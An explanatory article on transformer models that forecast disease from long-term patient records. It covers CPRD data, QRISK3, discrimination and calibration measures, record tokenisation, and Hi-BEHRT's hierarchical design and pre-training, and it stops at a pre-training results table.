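# Transformer models that predict disease from long-term patient records, and how far their risk forecasts can be trusted

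## What patient records contain and what a risk forecast claims

Clinical risk prediction means estimating the probability that a person will develop a particular disease within a stated time, based on what doctors know about them today. General practitioners (GPs) already do this with short scores built on risk factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Newer models use the transformer, the neural network design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They take in a patient's electronic health record (EHR), which is a dated, coded list of diagnoses, prescriptions, tests, procedures and visits from years of ordinary care. *Hi-BEHRT* (Li, Mamouei and colleagues, 2023) presents one such model, built from a database of about four million British patients, that forecasts heart failure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and stroke five years ahead.

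### The linked record

Those records came from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a government service that collects anonymised data from general practices and supplies them to researchers. Britain suits this kind of work because over 98% of the population has a GP, visits are free, and hospital specialists report key diagnoses back to the practice. Herrett, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Data Resource Profile*, counted 11.3 million patients from 674 practices in the database in July 2013. Most had died or were no longer registered. The remaining 4.4 million made up 6.9% of the UK population, the source of the "about 7%" in later papers.

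The smallest piece of such a record is a code. When a GP diagnoses type 2 diabetes, she picks the matching code from a fixed dictionary, and the software stores it with the date. British practices at that time used Read codes, a hierarchy of more than 96,000 terms covering symptoms, diagnoses, tests and habits. Prescriptions enter the record automatically, with a drug code and dosage, and many laboratories send their results electronically. CPRD groups entries into "consultations", which are the closest equivalent to visits, although a consultation need not involve a meeting and can hold several events, each with its own date. The standard research database leaves out the doctor's free-text notes because they often contain identifying details.

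A trusted third party then matches patients in consenting English practices to their hospital admissions, to death registrations with the cause of death, and to measures of how deprived their area is. Herrett and colleagues describe several gaps in the linked record. Researchers have to treat the absence of a code as the absence of the disease, so a person who never went to the doctor looks the same as a healthy one. GPs may weigh people more often when something is already wrong with them. The record doesn't show over-the-counter medicines or whether patients took their prescribed medicines, and prisoners, homeless people and private patients are largely missing.

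The datalink has also changed a good deal since Hi-BEHRT's data ended in 2015. The original database, now called CPRD GOLD, relies on one brand of practice software that English practices have mostly abandoned. *Data Resource Profile Update* (Sanchez-Santos, Axson and colleagues, 2025) found only seven English practices still contributing in January 2024. CPRD links individual patients to hospital data only in England. The English practices moved to a sister database, CPRD Aurum, which by December 2023 covered 16.0 million current patients, or 23.89% of the UK population, according to CPRD's *Release Notes* (2023). In April 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in a written answer, *General Practitioners* (2026), that 2,428 of the UK's 7,660 practices were taking part and that CPRD's funding could support 35% of the population at most.

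### One patient's timeline

The record of Joan, an invented patient, is a timeline that starts in 1996, when she registers with a practice that contributes to the datalink. In 2001 her GP enters a code for high blood pressure and prescribes a drug for it. A code for type 2 diabetes follows in 2006, and in 2008 she spends five days in hospital with pneumonia.

The model makes its forecast for Joan on 1 March 2010, when she is 65. This day is called the index date, or "baseline" in some papers. The model may use only the part of her record from before this date. The period that the forecast covers, called the horizon, runs from the index date to 1 March 2015.

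The model should forecast incident risk, the probability that somebody who does not yet have the disease gets a first diagnosis before the second mark. Joan has no heart failure in 2010, so it makes sense to forecast her risk of it. She already has diabetes, so a model that gave her a high risk of diabetes would only be repeating the code from 2006. "First diagnosis" means first recorded diagnosis. Li and colleagues took the earliest matching code in the general practice or hospital data, and the illness may have begun well before anyone entered that code.

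If a hospital first codes heart failure in June 2013, the event falls between the marks and Joan counts as a case. If the code first appears in 2016, she counts as a non-case for this horizon. If she moves in 2012 to a town whose practices do not contribute records, her line stops with no heart failure on it, and the researchers cannot tell what happened to her before March 2015, which is called censoring. Death from cancer in 2012 would also end her line, but it is a competing event because it makes later heart failure impossible. After a move, she could still develop heart failure without the researchers seeing it.

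### QRISK3, the score in use

Censoring is normal when forecasts look many years ahead. QRISK3, the standard English risk score, forecasts cardiovascular disease over ten years. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (2017), Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle followed 7.89 million people aged 25 to 84, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or took statins at the start. The median follow-up was 4.4 years, and only 27% of the cohort had ten years or more. The outcome was a first record of coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") in general practice, hospital or death data. A quarter of these events appeared only in the general practice record, so a study using hospital data alone would have missed them.

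QRISK3 uses predictors that its developers chose from earlier research and clinical guidelines. A woman's score needs twenty inputs, including age, ethnicity, area deprivation, smoking, body mass index, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, family history, diabetes, kidney disease and migraine. A man's score adds erectile dysfunction. The developers estimated a weight for each input with a Cox proportional hazards model, a survival method in which every risk factor multiplies the rate at which people who are still healthy fall ill. A patient who leaves after three years counts as at risk for those three years and then drops out of the calculation, so short records still contribute. The method assumes that patients who left would have had the same risk as similar patients who stayed.

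The code that ClinRisk (2017) published for the score turns the weights into a percentage with one line:

$$\text{risk} = 100 \times \left(1 - S^{\exp(a)}\right)$$

Here *a* is the weighted sum of the patient's risk factors, measured from an average patient, and *S* is the share of people with *a* = 0 who remain free of cardiovascular disease for ten years. For women, *S* is 0.98888. A non-smoking woman of 43 with average measurements, none of the listed conditions and the reference ethnicity has *a* = 0, so her risk is 1.1%. At 65, with nothing else changed, her risk is 7.7%. Type 2 diabetes raises it to 14.3%, and adding treated high blood pressure, which gives roughly Joan's profile, raises it to 16.6%.

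Doctors use these percentages to help decide treatment. NICE, which advises the health service in England, tells doctors in its guideline *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) to offer atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, to people whose ten-year QRISK3 score is 10% or more. Joan would be offered the drug, but if she had neither diabetes nor high blood pressure, her score would be 7.7% and the offer would not be automatic. NICE does tell doctors not to refuse a statin merely because the score is under 10%. In QRISK3's validation cohort, 17.2% of people scored 10% or higher. The guideline also warns that such scores can underestimate risk in several groups, including people treated for HIV and people who have recently stopped smoking.

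### What a transformer takes in

QRISK3 has an input for whether Joan has diabetes, but none for the year it began or whether it came before or after her high blood pressure. A transformer receives the codes in her record in order, each with her age at the time. It turns each code into a list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts each list based on all the others, an operation called self-attention. After several rounds, the numbers for "diabetes" in Joan's record differ from those in the record of a man who developed it at 30 and also has kidney disease. A final layer converts the result into a probability.

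Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, compared QRISK3 and other scores with BEHRT, the transformer on which Hi-BEHRT is based. BEHRT could use 3,858 codes for diagnoses, 390 for medications, 1,439 for tests and 679 for procedures. Nobody selected predictors for it or filled in missing values. The researchers attribute its advantage to its use of the order of events, the patient's age at each one and how they interact, whereas conventional scores capture few or no interactions.

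QRISK3 does contain interactions with age. In its published equation, type 2 diabetes multiplies a woman's hazard by 2.9 at age 43 and by 1.9 at 65. But its developers had to choose each of these terms and add it to the equation. Adding more risk factors does not seem to help much. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024) describes QR4, a proposed successor to QRISK3 with seven new risk factors for both sexes and two more for women. QR4 scored 0.835 for women, compared with 0.831 for QRISK3, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Any large gain from the same records probably has to come from the timing and combination of events, which a sequence model can use.

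Some of the information the model uses will reflect doctors' decisions rather than the patient's biology. A test appears in the record because a doctor had a reason to order it, so the model can use signs of the doctor's suspicion as well as signs of the disease. The forecast may still be good, but it will depend on how doctors work in a given place and year.

### Ranking people and getting the percentage right

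The scale in that comparison measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people who will have the event above those who will not. An example with five invented patients shows the calculation.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Event within the horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | yes |
| B | 55% | no |
| C | 40% | yes |
| D | 25% | no |
| E | 10% | no |

Pairing each patient who had the event with each who did not gives six pairs. In five of them, all except C against B, the patient who had the event has the higher predicted risk. This proportion of correctly ordered pairs, five sixths or 0.83, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of cases caught against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals that proportion.

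The C-index extends the idea to records with dates and censoring. It uses only pairs in which we can tell who had the event first. Suppose A had the event in year two and C in year four, while D left the practice after one year and B and E stayed to the end. D is excluded from every pair because D might have fallen ill before A or C. A and C now count as a pair, and the model ranked them correctly because it gave A, who fell ill sooner, the higher risk. Four of the five usable pairs are in the correct order, so the C-index is 0.80.

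A model's C-index depends on the population it is tested on, partly because people who share a major risk factor are harder to rank by risk. QRISK3, for example, scored 0.88 among all women in its original validation and 0.70 among women with type 2 diabetes.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, differs from AUROC in using precision, the share of flagged people who go on to have the event. The curve plots precision against recall, which doctors call sensitivity and which is the share of all cases that the model flags. A closely related measure, average precision, is calculated by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each true case. Precision is 1 out of 1 at A and 2 out of 3 at C, so the average is 0.83, which matches the AUROC here by coincidence.

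Now make the disease rarer. Replace B, D and E with ten copies each, so that two people in 32 have the event instead of two in five. The AUROC stays at 0.83, because C still outranks two thirds of the people without the event. Average precision drops to 0.58, because by the time the count reaches C the model has flagged twelve people and only two are cases. The model has not changed at all. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give the general form:

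$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{no event}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

The average is over cut-offs *t* set at the scores of people who had the event, and FPR is the share of people without the event who score above the cut-off. Only the second formula includes the event rate, which is also the AUPRC of a model with no skill. In the 2022 comparison, 3.3% of the heart failure cohort and 10.3% of the coronary heart disease cohort had the event, so a model with no skill would have an AUPRC of about 0.03 for heart failure and 0.10 for coronary heart disease. Li and colleagues stopped using average precision when they moved their models to other regions and later years, because it depends on the event rate.

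Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC better measures a model's performance on rare diseases. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022), an introductory text, calls AUPRC particularly useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading in such cases, and they criticise AUPRC for ignoring people the model correctly does not flag. McDermott and colleagues add that choosing models by AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which the disease is more common. Their proof and simulations support this warning, but tests on real datasets gave mixed results where the groups' event rates were close. With that caution, AUPRC can be used to compare two models on the same patients, but comparing it across cohorts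 with different event rates means little.

AUROC and AUPRC don't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the predicted events occur. The five predicted risks in the table add up to 2.0 expected events, and two occurred. Dividing every risk by ten would leave the order of the patients unchanged, and so both measures too, but no patient would reach a 10% treatment threshold. An unchanged model can also lose calibration when it is used in a place where the disease is rarer. Among the 32 patients, the original risks add up to about ten expected events, but only the same two occurred.

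QRISK3 has underestimated risk in one group and overestimated it in another. For women in its validation cohort, where its C-index was 0.88, the average predicted risk was 4.7% and the observed risk was 5.8%. Among some 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study, it overpredicted risk by as much as 20%, according to a summary in Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for GPs.

### Before a forecast can guide care

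Suppose a transformer puts Joan's five-year risk of heart failure at 12%. About twelve of every hundred patients with the same forecast should then develop heart failure within five years. That has to hold in Joan's region and in the current year, and for women of her age and background as well as for the average patient. The forecast must use only records from before the index date, and the developers need to have tested the model on the kind of people who come to a clinic, including those whose records later stop.

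Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a model can support decisions, because neither measure counts the harm of treating someone needlessly or of missing someone who needed treatment. To justify using the model, there must also be something useful to do for a patient at 12% risk, and acting on the forecast must leave patients better off than the care they would have had without it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can rank patients well, or match observed risks after doctors start using it, and still do harm when the decisions it prompts help to bring about the outcomes it predicted.

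## Turning a patient's history into model input

A transformer computes with numbers, but Joan's record is a list of dated codes from several coding systems. Developers have to decide which entries to keep and how to express when each one happened.

### One vocabulary from several dictionaries

Joan's GP recorded her diabetes as a Read code, while the hospital recorded her pneumonia in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. If both kinds of code went into the model unchanged, the same disease would appear as two unrelated items depending on who diagnosed it. For Hi-BEHRT, Li and colleagues converted the GP diagnoses to ICD-10 using one table from NHS Digital and another from SNOMED CT, a clinical coding system. Where the tables disagreed, they followed NHS Digital. They grouped drugs by section of the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard drug reference, and kept separate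 code systems for procedures and tests. They classed each patient as a current, former or non-smoker, and did the same for drinking.

Each item in the combined vocabulary is a token, the unit in which the model takes in a record. Blood pressure and body mass index can take many values, so Li and colleagues divided systolic and diastolic pressure into steps of 5 mmHg and body mass index into steps of 1 kg/m². A systolic reading of 168, for example, becomes the token "systolic 165–170". They accepted systolic values from 80 to 200, which makes 24 tokens. All other measurements enter without their values, so a cholesterol test appears only as a code for the test.

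Binning is convenient because it needs no change to the transformer, but it loses precision, as *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (2026) points out. Readings of 166 and 169, for example, both get the token for 165–170. The tokens also don't show that 165–170 is next to 170–175, so the model has to learn this from the data, which it seems able to do. In *Representation Before Training* (2026), a study of hospital records, the numbers that models had learned for percentile bins lay along smooth curves from the lowest bin to the highest, although the training never rewarded this.

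Disease codes can also be coarse or fine. For the original model in *BEHRT* (2020), Li, Rao and colleagues used only diagnoses and grouped them into 301 categories from Caliber, a dictionary that experts at University College London had checked. They acknowledged in the 2019 preprint that Caliber failed to map many codes. Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues (2026), in *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank*, lost nearly 14,000 of about 204,000 patients in the same kind of mapping. They compared 43 Caliber categories with 9,217 ICD-10 codes. Over five years, the ICD-10 model had a higher AUROC (0.951 against 0.874) but a much lower average precision (0.311 against 0.659). These scores don't compare the inputs fairly, because each model also had to predict its own list of diseases, and rare outcomes lower average precision. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) made a cleaner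 comparison by keeping the outcomes fixed, and found that four-character ICD-10 codes predicted no better than three-character ones.

### Joan's record in the BEHRT scheme

BEHRT represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until it is useful for prediction. It then adds three more lists of the same length:

$$x_i = E_{\text{code}}(c_i) + E_{\text{age}}(a_i) + E_{\text{segment}}(s_i) + P(v_i)$$

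Here *c* is the code, *a* the patient's age at the time and *v* the number of the visit in the sequence. The segment *s* alternates between A and B from one visit to the next to distinguish neighbouring visits. The model learns the numbers for code, age and segment during training. The position numbers *P* come from a fixed formula of sine and cosine waves, because few patients have long records and there would be little data for learning the late positions.

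Suppose Joan was born in June 1944 and has seven records before her index date of 1 March 2010. In March 2001 her GP diagnoses high blood pressure, measures it and prescribes a drug. In September 2006 the GP diagnoses type 2 diabetes, weighs her and prescribes a second drug. In November 2008 she goes into hospital with pneumonia. BEHRT puts a marker at the start of her history and another after each visit, so her seven records become eleven tokens. In the table, each marker takes the age, segment and position of the visit next to it.

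| Slot | Token | Age | Segment | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of record | 56 | A | 0 |
| 2 | high blood pressure (I10) | 56 | A | 0 |
| 3 | systolic 165–170 | 56 | A | 0 |
| 4 | drug for hypertension or heart failure (BNF 2.5) | 56 | A | 0 |
| 5 | end of visit | 56 | A | 0 |
| 6 | type 2 diabetes (E11.9) | 62 | B | 1 |
| 7 | body mass index 31–32 | 62 | B | 1 |
| 8 | drug for diabetes (BNF 6.1) | 62 | B | 1 |
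| 9 | end of visit | 62 | B | 1 |
| 10 | pneumonia (J18.9) | 64 | A | 2 |
| 11 | end of visit | 64 | A | 2 |

The 2020 model would have kept only the three diagnoses and the markers. The version that Li and colleagues later compared with Hi-BEHRT uses all the rows. For each row, it looks up the four embeddings, which are 150 numbers long, and adds them together. Blank tokens then fill Joan's sequence up to the model's limit of 256, so that every patient's input has the same shape. A batch of 32 patients becomes a block of 32 × 256 × 150 numbers, called a tensor, which the transformer processes.

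Rows 2 to 4 have the same age, segment and position, so swapping them changes nothing. That suits records in which the order of entries within a visit means little. The scheme also drops the length of a stay, so Joan's five days in hospital look the same as one day would. Because age is in whole years, two visits a week apart can look the same as two visits ten months apart. The input leaves out Joan's sex. The model can sometimes infer sex from conditions that only women or only men have, but Joan's record includes none. These two groups of conditions lay far apart in the preprint's map of disease embeddings.

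### Other ways to encode time

Med-BERT, an American model from about the same time (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, *Med-BERT*, 2021), adds together embeddings for the diagnosis code, the visit and the code's rank within the visit, but has none for age. The rank was available because American billing staff list the main diagnosis first. Rasmy and colleagues left out the marker between visits as redundant. They also dropped the start marker, which BEHRT uses to summarise the whole record, because a single token would lose information from a long history. Their vocabulary held about 82,000 diagnosis codes. For Joan, Med-BERT would receive the order of her three diagnoses but not her age or the gaps between them.

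*CEHR-BERT* (Pang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) inserts a token between visits to represent the gap. It has four "week" tokens for gaps under 28 days, eleven "month" tokens for longer gaps up to a year, and a single "long term" token for anything beyond. Each visit also has its own start and end tokens. With these additions, Joan's seven records would take up 15 places. Both of her gaps, five and a half years and a little over two, would get the same "long term" token.

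CEHR-BERT can still distinguish those gaps because it also encodes age and calendar date on a continuous scale. It passes each through a set of sine functions of the form sin(ω*t* + φ), where *t* is the age or date and ω and φ are learned during training. Ages of 62.1 and 62.9 then give different numbers, whereas a lookup table of whole years would treat them as the same age. CEHR-BERT joins the code, age and date numbers end to end and uses a small network layer to compress them to the original length, whereas BEHRT adds them. Delphi-2M, a more recent model of disease histories, also treats age as continuous.

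Pang and colleagues tested these parts on records from a New York hospital. One task was to predict heart failure in 114,564 people after their first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes.

| Input design, same transformer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full CEHR-BERT | 0.807 |
| BEHRT-style separators instead of time tokens | 0.795 |
| Med-BERT-style sequence with no extra tokens | 0.792 |
| Time tokens but no visit start and end tokens | 0.786 |
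| Age and date embeddings removed | 0.785 |
| Age and date added to the code, not joined | 0.767 |

The time tokens helped only when the sequence also marked where visits began and ended. Adding the age and date embeddings to the code embedding did worse than leaving age and date out, which suggests that the sum blurred the codes themselves. On the three other tasks the sum did worse still, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.07 below that of the model without age and date. This result may not apply to BEHRT's sum, because BEHRT looks up age in whole years and does not use sine functions of time. Including age and date at all helped less consistently, and the model predicted readmission of heart failure patients equally well without them. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), a successor to CEHR-BERT, reports a simulation on an invented task in which a model with time tokens soon reached perfect accuracy, while one that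 summed its embeddings had not reached it after 20,000 training steps.

### Self-attention and the cost of a long record

Extra tokens are expensive because of the way self-attention works. From each token's list of numbers the model computes three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. With *L* tokens these form three tables, *Q*, *K* and *V*, of *L* rows each, and the operation is

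$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of each query and key. To update Joan's diabetes token, the model multiplies its query with the key of every token in the record, which gives one score per token. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. If there were only three tokens, and high blood pressure scored 2, body mass index 1 and pneumonia 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new diabetes list is the average of the three value lists with those weights, so it now draws mostly on high blood pressure.

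The model scores each token against every token, including itself, so *L* tokens need *L*² scores. Each score takes about *d* multiplications, so the work grows as *L*²*d*, and doubling the record's length quadruples it. Joan's 11 tokens need 121 scores. A full BEHRT input of 256 tokens needs 65,536, and the model repeats the calculation in six parallel "heads" in each of its eight layers.

Records that contain only diagnoses are usually short enough to fit in a transformer's input. In *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction*, a limit of 128 tokens held the complete sequence for 97.3% of patients. When Li and colleagues added drugs, tests and measurements for Hi-BEHRT, they needed 1,220 tokens to cover about the same share. At that length, an ordinary transformer would compute 1.49 million attention scores per head and layer, 23 times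 as many as for 256 tokens. Hi-BEHRT therefore splits the record into short overlapping windows, and designers have reason to leave out tokens that add little to the prediction.

### Experiments on tokenisation

Until recently each team chose its own scheme, and papers compared whole models that differed in many ways at once. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, varied only the input. Using records of two million patients at a children's hospital in Toronto, they pre-trained eight transformers with the same core design, one for each combination of three yes-or-no choices about the input. Pre-training used no outcome labels; each model learned only to predict the next token. They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's output for 74 tasks, such as predicting an abnormal blood result, a transfusion or death in hospital.

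| Choice | Alternative | Gain in AUROC | Tasks improved | Change in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and value in one token | Separate tokens | 0.008 | 73 of 74 | −39.5% |
| Age in days as the position | Tokens for time gaps | 0.007 | 71 of 74 | −9.6% |
| Order, collection and result of a test as separate events | Result only | 0.007 | 64 of 74 | +35.6% |

The gains are small but consistent, and the first two came with less computation. Guo and colleagues traced the first gain, from combining each code and its value in a single token, to the meaning of the value tokens. When code and value are separate, the same "top tenth" token means high blood sugar after a glucose code and failing kidneys after a creatinine code, so the model has to learn each pairing. Without the values, the two schemes performed alike. Restoring them raised the AUROC by 0.009 for single tokens but did not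 raise it for separate ones. The difference remained when both schemes covered the same number of events, so shorter sequences did not explain it.

*Representation Before Training* also supports combining a test and its binned value in a single token, as Hi-BEHRT does with "systolic 165–170". With identical bins, single tokens raised the average score in all eight groups of tasks, by 0.002 to 0.033 where the measure was AUROC, although two of the eight gains could have been chance. Single tokens require a larger vocabulary. For 1,000 tests with ten bins each, a model needs 10,000 tokens, compared with 1,010 if codes and bins are separate. In CLMBR, a Stanford model that combines them, laboratory tests take up 37,590 of 65,536 codes, according to *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026). A developer can keep the vocabulary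 small by first merging local codes into a short standard list. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) did this for hospital stays and needed only 1,385 tokens in all.

The Toronto results conflict with CEHR-BERT's on whether time tokens help. Compared with a model given only the order of events, adding age in days raised the score by 0.003, while adding time tokens lowered it by 0.003. But half the Toronto patients had records spanning a day or less, and most of the tasks ended at discharge, so gaps of several years could hardly matter. Time tokens did help in Pang and colleagues' heart failure task, which is closer to a five-year forecast. Neither study establishes how best to represent time in decades of general practice records.

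Guo and colleagues also tested the Toronto models at an adult hospital in Boston, where about 70% of the codes had no counterpart in the Toronto vocabulary. The advantage of single tokens stayed at 0.008. The gain from age positions shrank to 0.002, which could be due to chance. It probably shrank because the models had learned the age patterns of children.

### What a missing code can mean

None of these schemes has a token for something that did not happen, so the model cannot tell a healthy person from someone nobody examined. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) treats the patient's visit and the clinician's decision to measure as separate steps leading to a measurement. Both can depend on how ill the patient is, but sicker patients do not always have more visits, since poor access to care may keep some of the sickest people away. Access and testing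 also differ between groups of patients.

Sicker people generally leave longer records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in New York. Patients graded by anaesthetists as severely ill had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest patients, and drug orders on nearly seven times as many. Requiring a minimum amount of data, such as the five visits required by BEHRT's developers, is therefore more likely to include sicker patients.

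Gaps in a patient's record remove more information about the order of events than about which diagnoses occurred. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) describes a test on Boston hospital records in which the order of two diagnoses was visible for 76.8% of pairs. After the researchers deleted three quarters of the encounters, both diagnoses remained for 79.4% of pairs, but their order was visible for only 12.9%. A similar loss may occur when a sequence model receives records from only one of the several hospitals that treated a patient.

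### When the test order predicts more than the result

The largest study of what ordering a test reveals about a patient, *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), covered all 669,452 eligible patients seen in one year at two other Boston hospitals. It measured how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was associated with the chance of survival, whatever the result, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die. They were less likely to die for 22 of the tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

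They then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. In 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor in 118 of them. For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well. Analysing hospital inpatients separately from other patients removed only part of the difference.

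Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one kind of test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs, so their figures do not measure how much timing would add to a transformer. BEHRT has no input for the hour of the day, but it does receive the number of visits and their rough spacing, and with Hi-BEHRT's wider vocabulary it also receives a code for each test. Its developers counted this as a strength, and in the preprint they gave the example of a patient whose visits suddenly become more frequent, which the model could use as a warning.

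The signal from a doctor's decision to order a test is hard to remove. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) shows that when a record stores an unmeasured value as a special code, standard ways of dividing up the predictive information cannot separate the patient's physiology from the doctor's decision. If doctors order a lactate test mainly when they suspect sepsis, part of lactate's apparent predictive power comes from their suspicion, even if the measured values add nothing. According to the paper, though, this signal is often among the most useful for prediction.

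A model that relies on when tests are done can misjudge risk at another hospital. If a hospital routinely takes blood from every inpatient at 4 am, a test at that hour is a much weaker sign of risk, and a model trained elsewhere would overestimate the risk of its patients. Habits also change over time in the same place. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses. They warn that a model built on such signals might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied the data, and would need updating even there. In a small example from the Toronto experiment, recording when staff ordered and collected each test improved forecasts in Toronto but not in Boston, where the data lacked those details.

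## How a hierarchical transformer reads a long record

When a record exceeds BEHRT's limit of 256 entries, the model keeps the latest 256 and discards the rest. In the heart failure cohort that Li and colleagues drew from the CPRD data, the median patient had 156 entries before the index date, but 33.7% had more than 256. In the validation data, patients with more than 256 entries were about four times as likely as the others to develop heart failure.

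Suppose Joan's record held 600 entries instead of seven, because it included every repeat prescription and routine blood test. Her high blood pressure is entry 40 and her diabetes is entry 300. BEHRT would receive only entries 345 to 600, which include neither diagnosis, although her repeat prescriptions would still suggest both. Hi-BEHRT, with its limit of 1,220 entries, would receive all 600.

### A local and a global transformer

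Hi-BEHRT first represents each entry as 150 numbers, using the same embeddings as BEHRT. It then divides the record into windows of 50 entries, each starting 30 entries after the one before, so neighbouring windows share 20 entries. The first three windows cover entries 1 to 50, 31 to 80 and 61 to 110.

A local transformer with four layers processes each window separately. Every entry can draw on the other 49 in its window but on nothing outside it. The result is a summary of the window, again 150 numbers long. A global transformer, also with four layers, then takes all the summaries in order and lets each draw on the others. A pooling layer condenses the output into one list for the whole patient, and a final layer turns that list into a risk. In symbols, with *x* for the embedded entries and *s* for the window summaries:

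$$s_j = \text{Local}\left(x_{30(j-1)+1}, \ldots, x_{30(j-1)+50}\right)$$

$$\text{risk} = f\left(\text{Pool}\left(\text{Global}(s_1, \ldots, s_n)\right)\right)$$

In Joan's longer record, entry 40 falls in the first two windows and entry 300 in the tenth. The local transformer can connect her high blood pressure with the readings and prescriptions around it, but only the global transformer can connect it with her diabetes, and only through the summaries.

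Li and colleagues adapted this design from work by Pappagari and colleagues, expecting it to suit patient records because entries close together in time are more likely to be related.

### What the windows save

The paper counts 39 windows in a full record. The usual formula gives 40, since (1,220 − 50)/30 + 1 = 40, and 39 windows would stop at entry 1,190. The difference hardly changes the cost. With 39 windows, the number of attention scores per head over all eight layers is

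$$4 \times 39 \times 50^2 + 4 \times 39^2 = 396{,}084$$

Nearly all of these come from the local transformer. The table compares this with BEHRT and with a flat transformer, which processes a whole sequence of the same length at once.

| Model | Longest record | Attention scores per head, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| BEHRT, 8 layers | 256 | 0.52 million |
| Flat transformer, 8 layers | 1,220 | 11.9 million |
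| Hi-BEHRT, 4 + 4 layers | 1,220 | 0.40 million |

Hi-BEHRT therefore processes almost five times as many entries as BEHRT while computing fewer attention scores. It computes a thirtieth as many scores as the flat transformer.

Besides computing attention scores, each layer multiplies every entry's numbers by several fixed tables, which takes about 122,000 multiplications per entry at Hi-BEHRT's sizes. This work grows in proportion to the number of entries, and because the windows overlap, Hi-BEHRT processes nearly 2,000 entries for a full record. In total, Hi-BEHRT needs a little under a quarter as many multiplications as the flat transformer at 1,220 entries, but between two and three times as many as BEHRT at 256. Li and colleagues call Hi-BEHRT less complex than BEHRT, which is true of its attention but not of its total computation.

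### Pre-training without codes to guess

Developers usually pre-train models like BEHRT by hiding some of the codes in a record and training the model to guess them from the rest. If the training program hides Joan's diabetes code, the right answer is E11.9, one item in a fixed vocabulary. This doesn't work for Hi-BEHRT's global transformer, because its inputs are window summaries rather than codes, and there is no list of correct summaries to check a guess against. Developers of some earlier hierarchical models pre-trained only certain parts and trained the rest from scratch.

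Li and colleagues wanted to pre-train the whole model, so they turned to "bootstrap your own latent" (BYOL), a method from image recognition. BYOL trains a network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same input, which requires no vocabulary of answers. It uses two networks of similar design with different weights. The online network learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The target network supplies the outputs that the online network has to match, and its own weights follow slowly behind:

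$$\zeta \leftarrow \tau\zeta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

Here *θ* is the online weights, *ζ* is the target weights and *τ* is a decay factor, set to 0.996. At each step the target network moves 0.4% of the way towards the online network, so an old set of weights loses half its influence after about 173 steps.

Half the time, the training program first cuts the record down to a random stretch, as if the patient had joined and left the practice on other dates. Whether or not it has cut the record, it then masks each entry with a probability of 20%. The local transformer turns each window into a summary. The program alters each summary in the online network with a probability of 50%, usually by setting it to zero and otherwise by adding random noise, but leaves the target network's summaries unaltered. The error is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, added up over the windows whose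 summaries were altered.

If the program blanks Joan's tenth window, for example, the online network has to use the windows before and after it to approximate the target network's output for the complete window. It is still filling in a gap, but the missing item is a summary of 50 entries instead of a single code.

Li and colleagues planned to pre-train the model for 1,000 passes through the records of 2.8 million patients, but completed 35 in ten days on two graphics processors. They then trained the model to predict each disease from 1% or 5% of the usual training data, with and without pre-training. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then AUPRC.

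| Disease | 1% of data, no pre-training | 1%, pre-trained | 5% of data, no pre-training | 5%, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.84 / 0.19 | 0.86 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.26 |
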